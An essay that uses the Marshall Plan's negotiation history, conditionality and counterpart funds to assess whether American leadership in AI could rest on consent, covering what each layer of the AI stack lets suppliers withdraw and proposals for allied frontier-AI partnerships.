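# Leadership by Consent or by Coercion: What the Marshall Plan Implies for Governing the Spread of AI

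## How the Marshall Plan worked and what AI suppliers control

Can a state that leads in artificial intelligence (AI) shape how other states use the technology through rules they accept? Most countries get much of their AI from abroad. A few firms, the largest of them American or Chinese, supply the chips, rented computing power and models, and the American and Chinese governments can influence who gets them and on what terms. Political scientists use "hegemony" for the position of a state strong enough to set most of the rules other states live by, whether those states accept the rules or have to put up with them.

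The Marshall Plan is a standard example of a hegemon leading by agreement. Officially called the European Recovery Program, it provided about $13 billion of American aid to sixteen countries between 1948 and 1952. Politicians have since called for new Marshall Plans for the Middle East, South Africa, Iraq, Greece and the countries hit by Ebola, among others. The Congressional Research Service's *The Marshall Plan*, a 2018 report for members of the US Congress, points out that people making these appeals usually cite the Plan's success or scale and leave out the details. The details matter most for AI. European governments helped write the terms and could decline them. American officials also pressed those governments hard, sometimes in the same week they asked them for ideas.

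### Three tests for consent

Consent here means agreement by a state that had a tolerable alternative (an outside option), a say in the terms (voice) and a way to leave (exit). A historian can check each part separately. The outside option is what the state would have had if it had refused. The state had a voice if its objections changed the agreement's text. Exit depends on what the state would lose by withdrawing later, which may be far more than it would have lost by never joining.

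An inducement is an offer that makes a state better off, usually in return for something. Coercion is a threat to make a state worse off than it was entitled to expect unless it complies. What a state is entitled to expect depends partly on what it has been promised. A government that simply declines to give a neighbour money has not threatened it, but promising the money, waiting until the neighbour has built its budget around it, and then withholding it over an unrelated dispute is coercion, even if the sum is the same. The line between inducement and coercion therefore shifts as the receiving state comes to rely on what it gets.

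Inducement does not guarantee consent either. A state that cannot feed its cities through the winter will accept food on almost any conditions. Nobody has threatened it, and the offer leaves it better off, but it had no tolerable alternative, so its signature is weak evidence that it likes the terms.

Real arrangements mix consent and coercion, partly because the same offer reaches states in very different positions. A creditor country with ample food and a bankrupt one may sign the same agreement but consent to it to very different degrees. The weaker side may also be able to rewrite some clauses of an agreement but not others. Both situations occurred under the Marshall Plan.

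### From the offer to the Paris report

Western Europe in 1947 was short of dollars more than factories. Industrial output had regained its prewar level in many countries, though not in France, Italy, West Germany, Belgium or the Netherlands. Food production had fallen to about four-fifths of its 1938 level, while the population had grown by a tenth, according to Lindsay (2026), in *The Announcement of the Marshall Plan*. The grain, fuel and machinery that Europeans lacked came largely from the United States, and Europeans could not export enough to earn the dollars that American sellers wanted. The Congressional Research Service puts the gap in gold and dollars for 1947 at over $8 billion.

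American officials considered the question of consent before they made any offer. In a 1947 discussion recorded by the State Department, the diplomat Charles Bohlen weighed two dangers. Washington would seem to be forcing "the American way" on Europe if it drew up the programme itself, but the programme might fail if the Europeans had the main responsibility. Bohlen proposed putting strong pressure on the Europeans to do the planning, by making clear that it was politically possible for Washington to fund only a plan of economic cooperation that they had made. Washington went on to do roughly this.

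Secretary of State George Marshall made the offer in a speech at Harvard on 5 June 1947. He named no sum. "The initiative, I think, must come from Europe," he said, in a passage that Hoffmann and Maier quote in *The Marshall Plan* (1984). He limited the American role to friendly help with drafting and later support as far as practical. He also warned that parties or groups seeking to prolong human misery for political profit "will encounter the opposition of the United States", a warning aimed mainly at Communist parties. Marshall invited every country in Europe, including the Soviet Union. According to Lindsay, he did so expecting Stalin to refuse. Moscow refused, as did the states under its pressure, including Czechoslovakia.

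Sixteen governments met in Paris on 12 July and set up the Committee of European Economic Cooperation to add up what they needed and what they could supply to one another. They first estimated their combined deficit with the dollar area at about $29 billion over four years. In their September report, they asked the United States for $19 billion and sought another $3 billion from the World Bank and other lenders.

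The Americans disliked the draft, which they saw as a shopping list. The sixteen countries disagreed about trade barriers, Germany and how much governments should direct their economies, and had added up their national requests instead of resolving these differences. On 7 September, the State Department told its negotiators that it was instructing its missions in every participating country with a view to "bringing pressure directly on participating governments" (*The Acting Secretary of State to Diplomatic Representatives*, 1947). The delegates in Paris would then hear from their own governments as well as from the American negotiators.

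What happened over the next four days is on record in a telegram from Jefferson Caffery, the American ambassador in Paris. With William Clayton, the State Department's senior economic official, and Lewis Douglas, the ambassador in London, he told the conference's British chairman, Sir Oliver Franks, that the report fell far short of anything the American public would accept. Six changes, they suggested, would improve Europe's case. As Caffery (1947) listed them in *The Ambassador in France (Caffery) to the Secretary of State*, they were:

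1. Each country should bind itself to the group to reach the production targets it had set for key goods.
2. The report should drop any hint that governments would stabilise their currencies only after aid had begun and output had risen.
3. Governments should commit themselves to reducing, and eventually eliminating, trade barriers among themselves.
4. Most capital equipment should go on a separate list, for the World Bank and other lenders to finance.
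5. The conference should "recess" instead of adjourning, and put off its formal session.
6. If aid was assured, the participants should form a permanent organisation with power to review each country's performance.

The Congressional Research Service gives a slightly different list. Its fifth item is formal recognition of common objectives and a common responsibility for reaching them, in place of Caffery's point about recessing. The other five match closely. Attaching policy requirements to aid is called conditionality, and it entered the Marshall Plan with these six points, seven months before there was any aid.

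The Europeans did not give way on everything. Franks thought the points on finance and equipment acceptable and had hopes for the one on production, but he said two weeks of concentrated bargaining had exhausted what was possible on trade barriers. The Scandinavian delegate objected that Norway could do nothing about British coal output and should take on no obligation concerning it. Clayton explained that the obligation would be Britain's, owed to its partners in exchange for theirs. But the Dutch delegate had already told Franks that the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg would not sign a report the Americans called unacceptable, and the French reversed their position overnight. The foreign ministers' meeting was postponed from 15 to 22 September, and the committee agreed to label the document "provisional" or "a first report", as Douglas (1947) recorded in *The Ambassador in the United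 Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*. Caffery expected the final text to look "neither black nor white", a compromise between American essentials and Europe's attachment to national sovereignty. According to the Congressional Research Service, the version the ministers signed included all six obligations.

By the definition above, this was mostly inducement with hard conditions rather than coercion, since nobody had yet promised the sixteen countries any money and the United States was threatening only to give none. It is less clear that they all had an acceptable alternative. In its own telegram, the State Department cited a "rapid deterioration" in France, Italy and the United Kingdom that would probably require American action before the end of the year. In December, Congress had to approve $522 million of emergency food and fuel to get France, Italy and Austria through the winter.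 Those three countries had a voice in Paris, but it is hard to argue that they could comfortably have walked out.

### The votes in Congress

The American negotiators kept telling the Europeans that Congress would never pay for a bad plan, and the risk was real. President Harry Truman was a Democrat facing a Republican Congress in an election year, and opponents called the plan "money down a rat hole" and a socialist blueprint. In October 1947 Truman joked that it would have no chance if it were named after him instead of Marshall. The administration gave Arthur Vandenberg, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, a large role in shaping the bill. It also appointed a committee that included many industrialists to vouch for the plan and sent cabinet members around the country to make speeches. The two houses heard witnesses on a total of 57 days.

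Truman asked in December 1947 for about $17 billion over four and a quarter years. In its January 1948 statement to Congress, reproduced by the Marshall Foundation (1948), the administration put the first fifteen months at $6.8 billion, some 20 per cent below the Paris estimates on a comparable basis. Congress then authorised $5.3 billion for twelve months. At this stage, legislators had shortened the commitment but barely changed the monthly amount ($442 million against $453 million). The Senate passed the bill by 69 votes to 17 on 13 March 1948, and the House by 329 to 74 on 31 March. A Communist coup in Prague weeks earlier had settled many doubts. Truman signed the bill on 3 April.

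A clause in the funding section of the *Foreign Assistance Act of 1948* rules out reading the law as an express or implied commitment to provide any specific assistance to any country. The U.S. Congress also limited the authorisation to one year so that later Congresses could decide again. De Long and Eichengreen (1991), in *The Marshall Plan*, nonetheless describe the Plan as a multi-year commitment, unlike earlier relief, which Washington could cut off at any time and which recipients experienced as a windfall each time it was renewed. Both descriptions are partly right. The announced four-year horizon let European treasuries plan, while the annual vote gave them a reason every spring to stay in good standing with Washington.

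Congress also protected American interests in smaller ways. It required at least half the tonnage bought in the United States to travel on American ships if they were available at market rates. A quarter of the wheat sent as grants had to be shipped as flour, which suited American millers. The administrator had to withhold supplies from a participating country if they would be used to make goods that the United States itself would refuse, on security grounds, to license for export to the non-participating European country receiving them. This rule extended American export controls, which are legal restrictions on sending goods, software or access abroad, to goods that recipients made with American supplies.

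### The agreements and the agencies

Every country that wanted aid had to sign an agreement with the United States. Congress listed ten subjects for these agreements to cover where they applied, including raising production, stabilising the currency and balancing the budget "as soon as practicable", lowering trade barriers, selling the United States raw materials it was short of, publishing quarterly accounts of the aid, and providing relevant information on request.

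The signatories won real changes to the effect of the text by objecting to it. Sir Stafford Cripps, Britain's finance minister, described the negotiations to the House of Commons on 29 June 1948. The Europeans had sent a small joint body to Washington to negotiate one master text for all of them, with each country keeping the right to speak for itself. Britain would use its "best endeavours" to carry out the policy clauses, and Cripps (1948) told the House that the government would be the sole judge of what those endeavours were. An interpretative note established that the balanced budget clause did not forbid a deficit in a given year. Another provision recorded that Britain had no duty to sell off its citizens' American assets.

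Cripps was trying to persuade a sceptical House, and two details in the same speech point the other way. First, aid would stop unless Britain signed by 6 July, and he had promised Parliament a full debate before signature, on 5 and 6 July. Members were free to reject the agreement, but the debate would end on the day of the deadline. Second, an exchange of letters would entitle Washington to reconsider its help to Britain if the more important British colonies stayed out.

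The exit terms favoured the United States. The agreement ran to the end of June 1953. Either government could leave earlier by declaring that the agreement's basic assumptions had changed, but three months of consultation and up to six months' notice meant that leaving could take nine months. The American administrator could act faster under the statute. He had to end aid if he found that a country was breaking its agreement and no milder remedy would work better, or if changed conditions meant that the aid no longer served the American national interest. Ending aid included stopping scheduled supplies that had not yet arrived. So although Britain alone judged whether it was using its best endeavours, the administrator decided whether its aid continued.

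Switzerland attended the Paris conference and joined the Europeans' organisation, and it stayed a member even though it declined to sign an agreement with the United States. The Swiss government said it needed no dollar aid and did not want the Americans to have a right to check on the Swiss economy. As a rich neutral state with a sound currency, Switzerland easily met the test of having a tolerable alternative. Its case shows that a state in that position could refuse, but it is much weaker evidence that Greece or Austria could have done so.

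The administrator ran the Economic Cooperation Administration (ECA), a new agency that Congress created outside the State Department, partly because Republicans distrusted the department. Congressional leaders wanted a Republican businessman for the post, and the first administrator, Paul Hoffman, was the Republican president of the Studebaker car company. Averell Harriman, who had been Truman's secretary of commerce, ran the agency's European headquarters in Paris with a staff of about 600. The ECA also kept a mission in almost every participating country, led by a chief who ranked just below the head of the American embassy and was responsible for the programme there. The missions tracked the money, dealt with ministries day to day, and reported home. They had to judge whether a government's economic policy was working without appearing to run it, and they were sometimes clumsy about it.

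The recipients founded their own body, the Organization for European Economic Cooperation (OEEC), on 16 April 1948, which satisfied the last of the six American points. Each year every member submitted a programme of its needs, the members examined one another's programmes, and the OEEC recommended to the ECA how to divide the total. Governments therefore had to defend their requests to rivals for the same money, with less available each year, and they bickered a great deal. The OEEC's first figure for the Bizone, the joined American and British occupation zones of Germany, proved too low, and Time's *Corrective Lurch* reported a final settlement of $414 million, less $10 million in exports that the zone would contribute.

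The OEEC could only recommend how to divide the aid, because the U.S. Congress had barred the administrator from giving any foreign or international organisation his authority over how much aid to give or how to provide it. In 1949 the Europeans still decided almost all of the division. Two OEEC officials, Baron Snoy and Robert Marjolin, worked out a split of about $3.78 billion that every delegation accepted. The ECA then asserted its control by insisting on holding back $150 million of it for a common pool, and proposed cutting each country's share by 4 per cent.

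### Who got what

The figures in the table come from American aid records that the Congressional Research Service reprints. They cover 3 April 1948 to 30 June 1952, and the shares are calculated from the total that went to individual countries.

| Recipient | Aid ($ million) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3,190 | 25% |
| France | 2,714 | 21% |
| Italy | 1,509 | 12% |
| West Germany | 1,391 | 11% |
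| Netherlands | 1,084 | 8% |
| Greece | 707 | 5% |
| Austria | 678 | 5% |
| Belgium and Luxembourg | 559 | 4% |
| Denmark, Norway, Turkey, Ireland, Sweden, Portugal and Iceland together | 1,089 | 8% |
| Regional programmes | 407 | – |
| Total | 13,326 | |

The sixteen recipients here differ from the sixteen governments that met in Paris. The recipients include West Germany, which had no government of its own to send, and exclude Switzerland, which attended but took no aid. Other estimates of the total run from $10.3 billion to $13.6 billion, depending on when the writer thinks the Plan ended and which related programmes are included.

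Grants made up more than 90 per cent of the money. By one breakdown, the ECA spent $11.7 billion on grants and $1.14 billion on loans. The loans were cheap, at 2.5 per cent interest over as long as 35 years, and most came early because Congress had reserved $1 billion of the first year's total for loans and guarantees. After that, Hoffman resisted lending more because European governments would have to earn dollars to repay the loans, and the Plan was meant to relieve their shortage of dollars. *The Marshall Plan, 1948-1951*, an economic historian's overview, gives the same reason for the small share of loans. Relying on grants also meant that most recipients finished the programme without a large new debt to Washington, which removed one ordinary source of pressure on them afterwards.

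### What happened when a French firm bought a machine

Most of the aid reached Europe as goods, and little of it as cash. Payment for those goods created a second sum of money, in local currency, that mattered nearly as much as the dollars. A hypothetical purchase shows how this worked.

A French engineering firm wants an American machine tool that costs $100,000. It has francs, but the seller in Ohio wants dollars. The French government includes the machine in its programme, the ECA approves it, and the ECA pays the seller the $100,000. The firm still pays the full price, but to the French side and in francs, which at a round 350 to the dollar comes to 35 million. The French government deposits that amount in a special account. Money in such accounts was called counterpart funds because it was the local counterpart of the American grant.

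Five per cent of the deposit, 1.75 million francs, is reserved for the ECA to spend on its own running costs in France or on raw materials that the United States wants. The original statute does not include the 5 per cent figure, which Cripps described in June 1948 as a recent provision by Congress. The remaining 33.25 million francs belong to France, but under the U.S. Congress's terms France can spend them only on purposes that its government and the ECA administrator agree on, such as steadying the currency or raising production. If French planners propose a power station, the francs stay in the bank unless the ECA approves.

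The $100,000 of American money has given a firm a machine that France had no dollars to buy, and has left the French treasury with most of the machine's price to spend on public investment. The 35 million francs are out of circulation while they sit in the account, which helps against inflation, but the pressure returns when someone spends them. Washington and Paris both had to agree to any project before the French money could be spent on it.

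By the end of 1951, according to the Congressional Research Service, the accounts had produced the equivalent of about $8.6 billion, of which the ECA had approved about $7.6 billion for use. About $4.8 billion of that was for investment. Power, transport and communications took 39 per cent of the investment money, manufacturing 16 per cent, farming 14 per cent, low-cost housing 12 per cent and mining 10 per cent. France accounted for half of what governments spent on production. By August 1951, more than $160 million of the American five per cent had gone to administration and to raw materials, including nickel in New Caledonia, chromite in Turkey and bauxite in Jamaica, much of it in territories that had sent no representatives to Paris.

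Washington's power to approve spending gave it more influence over policy in some countries than in others, depending on what they wanted the money for. American influence was considerable in countries such as France that put the money into capital projects, since every project needed approval. Britain thought that spending its sterling funds would be inflationary and used them to pay down government debt, which left the ECA with little to approve or refuse.

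### What an AI supplier can take back

Once a machine tool had been delivered to a French factory, the United States could not stop the factory from using it. The ECA could still delay the next shipment or block the release of francs held in the bank. With AI, whether a supplier can stop use after delivery depends on which part of the technology a country has received.

The AI stack is the industry's term for the layers a user needs to run AI. Chips are at the bottom, data centres house them, cloud companies rent out their computing power over the internet, models perform the tasks, and applications let doctors, clerks or soldiers use the models. The table lists the main suppliers and what each can withdraw from a customer who already has the product.

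| Layer | Main suppliers | What the supplier can withdraw after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Nvidia, AMD and Google in the United States and Huawei in China design them; TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced ones | New sales, repairs and software updates. Installed chips normally go on running |
| Data centres | Local builders and power companies, specialist operators, the large cloud firms | Little, unless the supplier also runs the site |
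| Cloud services | Amazon, Microsoft and Google; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent | The whole service, at once |
| Closed models | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Access, at once |
| Open-weight models | Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, Mistral in France, several American firms | Future versions only |
| Applications | Thousands of software firms in many countries | Access, where the application runs online |

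The two layers that a supplier can switch off, closed models and rented computing, are services. A hospital that uses a closed model sends each question over the internet to computers the supplier controls, and never holds a copy of the model itself. If the supplier cancels the hospital's account, by choice or on a government's orders, the hospital immediately loses access to the model. Contracts and courts may offer compensation later, but they do not keep the service running in the meantime. Rented computing works the same way, except that the customer may also lose access to its own data and software on the supplier's machines.

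Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves, and run the model without the maker's continuing permission. Once a ministry has the file, it can copy it, keep it offline and adapt it. The maker can change the licence on the next version or stop publishing new ones, but it cannot remotely delete the ministry's copy. That makes the weights the part of the stack most like the machine tool, except that they do not wear out, though they may quickly seem outdated beside newer models.

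Chips are an intermediate case. They normally keep working after a sale, whatever the seller or its government later decides, so a ban takes effect slowly, as hardware fails or becomes outdated and the owner cannot replace it. The chip supply chain also has bottlenecks at earlier stages. One Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced circuits, so the Dutch government, and governments with influence over it, have a say in who can make such chips.

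The layers also depend on one another, so owning one can give a country little control without the next. If a ministry downloads a Chinese or French open-weight model and runs it on an American cloud, nobody can take the model away, but an American firm can switch off the computers it runs on. If the ministry moves the model to chips in its own building and its own staff hold the passwords, the supplier still controls only repairs, updates and the next generation. A foreign company can also control a data centre on national soil if it operates the centre and holds the administrator accounts.

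## The view that American leadership rested on consent

Those who think American leadership rested on consent start from the requests that most Western European governments made in the late 1940s. These governments asked the United States for loans, then for recovery aid, then for a promise to defend them, and each request tied them more closely to Washington. They kept asking even though a state that depends on a foreign supplier for something essential has good reason to keep the dependence small.

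### Invitations to Washington

The Norwegian historian Lundestad (1986) gave this view its best-known phrase in *Empire by Invitation?*, which argued that if American expansion after the war had created an empire, it was "to a large extent an empire by invitation". The invitations came from governments and were both economic and military. Britain and France had sought dollar loans before the Marshall Plan. Their foreign ministers, Ernest Bevin and Georges Bidault, took up Marshall's offer within two weeks of his speech and then called the Paris conference. In March 1948 Britain, France, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed a defence treaty at Brussels and sought American backing, which they got in the North Atlantic Treaty a year later. Lundestad tentatively found that the public in these countries often shared their governments' attitude. The Soviet Union, by contrast, frequently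 had to use force to get its way.

The invitations explain why Europeans let the Americans in, but the United States was also willing to come and had its own reasons. Congress wrote some of the smaller ones into the aid law, which guaranteed cargoes for American ships and business for American flour millers. Lundestad describes American expansion in the first postwar years as more striking than Soviet expansion, since Americans had influence in most corners of the world while the Soviet Union had little beyond its border areas. He estimates that the American empire lasted about thirty years. By the 1970s, he argues, the American lead had shrunk and European invitations had become much more ambiguous, and he suspects that the cost of running the empire contributed to the decline.

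A request for help is better evidence of consent than a signature, because the weaker side has moved first. But a government running out of grain will also ask for help, and it may have nobody else to ask. Glaser (2019), an American political scientist who doubts much of the consent view, draws on the scholar Lloyd Gruber to caution that a state may join an international order because it is going ahead anyway, without preferring it to other possible orders.

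### Growth instead of a fight over shares

Maier (1977), in *The politics of productivity*, looked to American domestic politics to explain why European politicians found the American terms so easy to accept. Business leaders and reformers had fought over the economy before and during the New Deal, and neither side had won. They reached a truce by agreeing on efficiency, which both could treat as impartial, and by blaming wasteful monopolies. American officials then applied the same idea abroad, trying to turn political disputes into questions of output and "to adjourn class conflict for a consensus on growth".

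In Harvard Magazine, for the fiftieth anniversary of Marshall's speech, Maier wrote that the dollars let Europeans invest without first closing their trade deficits through austerity, so workers did not have to pay for the recovery out of their wages.

In a hypothetical example, a country produces goods worth 100 and uses goods worth 104, of which 84 go to consumption and 20 to investment. The extra 4 come from the United States, but the country has no dollars to pay for them. Without aid, it can use only 100. If the government protects investment, consumption drops from 84 to 80, a cut of nearly 5 per cent for people who are already short of food. If it protects consumption, investment drops from 20 to 16, and the recovery slows. A grant of 4 lets the country maintain both.

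The Marshall Plan also spared centrist politicians a fight they might have lost. They could offer workers gradual social reform and employers new machinery, and blame neither for the shortage. Governments did not have to impose hardship to qualify, since the size of each allocation depended on the payments deficit the government expected. The Americans mostly let Europeans spend the counterpart funds as they wished. France, for example, put its francs into the national plan run by Jean Monnet. Maier wrote in Harvard Magazine that American advisers occasionally vetoed a pork-barrel project but found it hard to impose alternatives. If he is right, the two sides wanted similar enough things that the Americans often had little need to apply pressure.

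Maier's account is not entirely flattering to the Americans. In his 1977 article he described them as trying to isolate Communist parties and labour unions that stood in the way of production, and he left open whether another approach would have brought more equality. He also attributed the success of the American approach to nearly two decades of high growth. Employers and unions had put off their dispute over how to divide income on the understanding that there would soon be more of it, and growth provided it.

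### Why a strong state might limit itself

Lundestad and Maier were explaining one period, while Ikenberry's *After Victory* (2000) proposed a general theory of what the winners of major wars do with their power. It has become the standard academic case for leadership by consent. The theory rests on what Ikenberry calls institutional binding, in which a leading state accepts rules and procedures that limit its future use of power so that others will cooperate with it. The argument has four steps.

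1. Victory gives a state a windfall of power. The state can use it to dominate the others, it can go home, or it can try to turn it into an order that lasts. The last course means giving up some gains now for a position that will hold up later.
2. Weaker states fear both of the other courses. They worry that the leader will dominate them and that it will abandon them, and while they worry about either they have reason to keep their distance.
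3. The leader can calm these fears by working through institutions that restrict what it does and give the others a say. In Ikenberry's phrase, such institutions "limit the returns to power". A state that comes out ahead in one dispute cannot use the win to make its advantage permanent, so the losers can afford to accept the result.
4. States that accept the rules need less policing. The leader then spends less on threats and payments than it would if it had to force each decision through, and restraint pays for itself.

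The third step is the hard one, because a state strong enough to write the rules is usually strong enough to break them. Ikenberry has two answers. First, institutions are "sticky", meaning that leaving them is hard once governments have built their routines and plans around them. Second, a democracy makes its decisions in the open, where allies can follow them and lobby for changes, so its promises are easier to believe than a dictator's. In *Crisis of the Old Order*, a chapter from a later book, he wrote that under the resulting bargain the United States provided "services" to other states, chiefly security and a commitment to stability and open markets.

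The Marshall Plan only partly fits the theory. The recipients had real influence over the agreements and the division of the money, but the United States bound itself very little, since Congress voted the aid a year at a time and promised nothing specific. Ikenberry concedes more generally that the United States tried to lock other states in while "leaving itself as unencumbered as possible". His better examples of binding are NATO and the other permanent organisations of the period.

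### What would count against the argument

If Ikenberry is right, binding should be most common among democracies and where the gap in power is wide, since a wide gap gives the leader more to offer and the others more to fear. In 1815, the first of the three settlements he compares, Britain led, but most of the other powers were autocracies, and a proposed general security guarantee failed because they could not make believable commitments. In 1945 the gap was enormous and the main partners were democracies, and the United States built more institutions than any earlier victor had.

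The settlement of 1919 is a difficult case for Ikenberry's theory. The leading Western powers were democracies and a deal was within reach, yet it collapsed. Ikenberry blames Woodrow Wilson's stubbornness, poor use of American power and missed chances. He may well be right, but the theory rests on only three main cases, so having to explain one of them by personality weakens it.

The postwar decades are hard to interpret, as Ikenberry also accepts, because fear of the Soviet Union would have kept the allies together with or without binding. The years after 1991 are a better test. Many observers expected the Western institutions to break down, regional blocs to form, and Germany and Japan to start balancing against the United States. Ikenberry (1998) argued in *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* that none of this had happened and that it was unlikely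 to. NATO later admitted new members, from Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic in 1999 to Sweden in 2024.

That result supports Ikenberry's view but does not prove it. Some realists, who explain international politics mainly by the distribution of power, replied that American power was too great for anyone to balance. Glaser goes further, arguing that the Soviet threat is enough to explain NATO's cohesion in the Cold War and that a powerful state cannot bind itself when the stakes are high enough. Schweller, in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praised the book as a "hugely successful first step" but was sceptical of binding institutions.

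A leader abandoning its commitments when they become inconvenient would be the strongest evidence against the theory, and there has been a good deal of such evidence since 2025. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America’s Retreat?* (2026), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, describes American withdrawals from United Nations bodies and from climate and human rights agreements, and the dismantling of the American aid agency USAID in 2025. It argues that a fragmented world of overlapping regional orders is more likely than outright collapse. *Don’t Give Up on Global Order*, from the Stanford research centre CISAC, reports that many Americans have gone further and concluded that the old order is "dead and buried", a consensus it argues against.

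Ikenberry has partly changed his forecast. In a February 2026 interview, *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), he said that a collapse had become more likely and that the administration was actively trying to undermine the order. He still thought the institutions "very hard to kill". The president cannot formally leave NATO without Congress, though he can weaken it from within, and countries such as Canada, Japan and Australia have their own reasons to keep the institutions going. But he expected allies to keep worrying, even under a friendlier president, that the United States might turn unilateral again. He said that restoring American credibility would require Congress to limit what presidents can do by executive order and take back its role in tariffs and security.

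This is a larger retreat than it may look. In *After Victory*, democracy was a reason to trust the leading state's promises. It now appears that the same open elections can bring in a president who rejects those promises, and that much of the restraint on American power depended on presidents' habits and could end when those habits did. The institutions have lasted better than the restraint, though the United States is less involved in them.

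### Voters who did not send the invitation

An older objection to the consent view concerns who consented. In the French election of November 1946, the Communists won about 28 per cent of the vote, more than any other party. The Italian Communists had won about 19 per cent in June of that year. Both parties were out of government by May 1947, a few weeks before Marshall's speech. The French and Italian cabinets that welcomed the Plan had therefore just lost the ministers most likely to oppose it, and the two countries later received about a third of the aid.

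The obvious reply is that states consent through their governments, and these governments had parliamentary majorities. In April 1948 Italian voters gave the Christian Democrats about 48 per cent and the joint Communist and Socialist list about 31 per cent, although Washington had warned that a Communist victory would end aid to Italy. The Communists also partly excluded themselves. In September 1947 Moscow told the foreign Communist parties to prepare for a long confrontation, and the French and Italian parties then led provocative strikes that failed. Maier, in Harvard Magazine, describes them as retreating "into a political ghetto at Moscow's behest". He doubts that Western Europe would have gone Communist without the Plan, though he thinks the "mean and dispirited politics" of the late 1930s might have returned. If he is right, the majorities did not depend on American money.

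The governments that consented to American leadership may have owed some of their staying power to American aid. Machado (2014), in *Analyzing the Marshall Plan*, reports the view of some writers that the Plan's real success was political, and that in Italy and West Germany it "empowered and entrenched" centrist parties friendly to the United States. On that view, a government's consent in 1951 resulted partly from the aid it had accepted in 1948. Maier, in his account of how aid won over the working class, explicitly excepts France and Italy, where Communist loyalties stayed strong. The view that American leadership rested on consent therefore works well for Norway or the Netherlands. In France and Italy, elected majorities agreed to a programme that a very large minority opposed, and American officials were trying to isolate that minority's parties and unions.

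### An allied project for advanced AI

The AI version of the consent view is a proposal for an American-led alliance whose members accept common rules on safety and security and in return share access to the technology. Some calls for an "AI Marshall Plan" would give the other members rather less than that. OODA Loop's *Behind the Curtain*, a partial reprint of a column based on conversations with executives and officials, lists a "super-alliance" against China as the first step. The United States would bring together Canada, Europe, Australia, Japan, South Korea, India, much of the Middle East and parts of Africa and South America. The columnists describe the members as "like-minded countries that play by America's AI rules" and help to secure supplies such as rare earth minerals. Their description does not suggest that members might write some of the rules. The columnists do report that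 many chief executives were mystified by President Trump's alienation of Canada and Europe, the allies such a plan would need first.

Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, worked out a much fuller design in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He proposed a "US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership for Frontier AI", alongside an international AI agency and a treaty on chips. Frontier AI means the largest and most capable models. His argument starts with what training them will require. By 2030, he estimated, developers could train a model with about 10,000 times the computing used for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. That would take tens of millions of top-end chips, about as much power as a city of a million people uses, and hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could raise that much alone, and those that could would be risking the whole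 company. Governments and companies could instead share the cost, and each would contribute something the others lack.

| Participant | Main contribution besides money |
|---|---|
| United States | The site, the security services, chip designers and the large cloud firms |
| Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | The machines, factories and materials that chips depend on |
| United Kingdom, Canada | AI researchers and long experience of sharing intelligence with Washington |
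| Canada, France, Scandinavia | Cheap electricity and spare capacity to generate it |
| Companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic | Engineers, working methods and private investment |

The partnership would begin with a pilot in which members jointly bought one cluster of chips and trained one large model, with risk assessments and safety tests before, during and after training. If the pilot went well, the members would pay for a bigger cluster every year or two. Later the partnership would absorb the remaining private and national projects, and finally it would become a place to negotiate and verify agreements with rivals outside it, such as China.

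Users in member countries could send requests to the model over the internet at a central site, or the partnership could transfer the model's weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would adapt the model and offer it locally. Belfield presents this as a choice between security and efficiency, since central access makes theft harder. The choice matters at least as much for consent, because the operator could immediately cut a country off from the central site, but not from weights held by the country's own licensee. Inspectors would still monitor the licensee to prevent copying and dangerous retraining.

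Belfield considers making decisions by unanimity, by one vote per member, or by votes weighted by contribution. He expects the United States to reject all three because they could end in deadlock or in a defeat for Washington. More probably, the American government would decide and the other members would be "notified or consulted". They could still negotiate terms before joining, raise objections afterwards, and withdraw at any time.

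This is formally a weaker position than the OEEC had in dividing Marshall aid. But Europe in 1947 had almost nothing the Americans needed, while today's allies have ASML's machines and TSMC's factories. Belfield suggests that if the United States tried to exclude them, they might start a joint project and withhold those supplies. He calls this very much a second-best alternative, mainly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan rely on American protection against China. Still, the allies' security in his plan comes from what they could withhold, and the leader hardly binds itself at all. The same paper describes chips that would bind the leader by starting a large training run only after every party has approved it cryptographically. This amounts to a veto for each party, which a government unwilling to be outvoted is unlikely to accept.

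The later stages also involve some pressure. Chipmakers would sell their best products to the partnership first, and perhaps only to it. Belfield notes that nobody would ban private developers from training frontier models, but they would be unable to buy the chips. For a company or country that had been buying them freely, this is closer to a threat than an offer.

Belfield compares his plan with a purely private project and a purely American one. He ranks it first for legitimacy, safety, peace, avoiding an adversarial race and resistance to misuse, second for security, and last for feasibility. He also expects rivals to find it less frightening, because an American president would struggle to secretly persuade a dozen allies and companies to join a surprise attack. Ikenberry makes a similar claim about the end of the Cold War. He argues that the Soviets accepted a united Germany in NATO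 partly because Western institutions made it less likely that anyone would exploit Soviet weakness. Glaser rejects this reasoning, arguing that we can learn little from institutions among allies about how those allies will treat outside states. In Belfield's plan, the members also restrict the outside country's supply of chips, which seems likely to worry it more than the committee structure would reassure it.

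In 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, proposed sorting America's allies into tiers in its *Memorandum for President Trump on Allies & Partners*. The most capable and secure partners would develop sensitive technology together, on the model of Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Friendly countries with less to contribute would get "AGI for Peace", named after President Eisenhower's offer of civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. These countries would receive restricted models or finished applications for managing power grids, discovering drugs, improving harvests and catching fraud in public spending, but not the model weights. They could move up a tier as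 their capabilities grew, and a new allies-only bank would finance digital infrastructure.

The lower tier fits Maier's account, because it offers governments growth and better services as a reason to side with Washington, and many might welcome it. In return, SCSP writes, recipients "could be asked to collaborate on non-proliferation subjects yet to be determined". These governments could not explain clause by clause what they were agreeing to, as Cripps could to the House of Commons in 1948. Marshall's offer was also open to the Soviet Union, whereas SCSP argues that institutions which include rivals no longer serve American interests.

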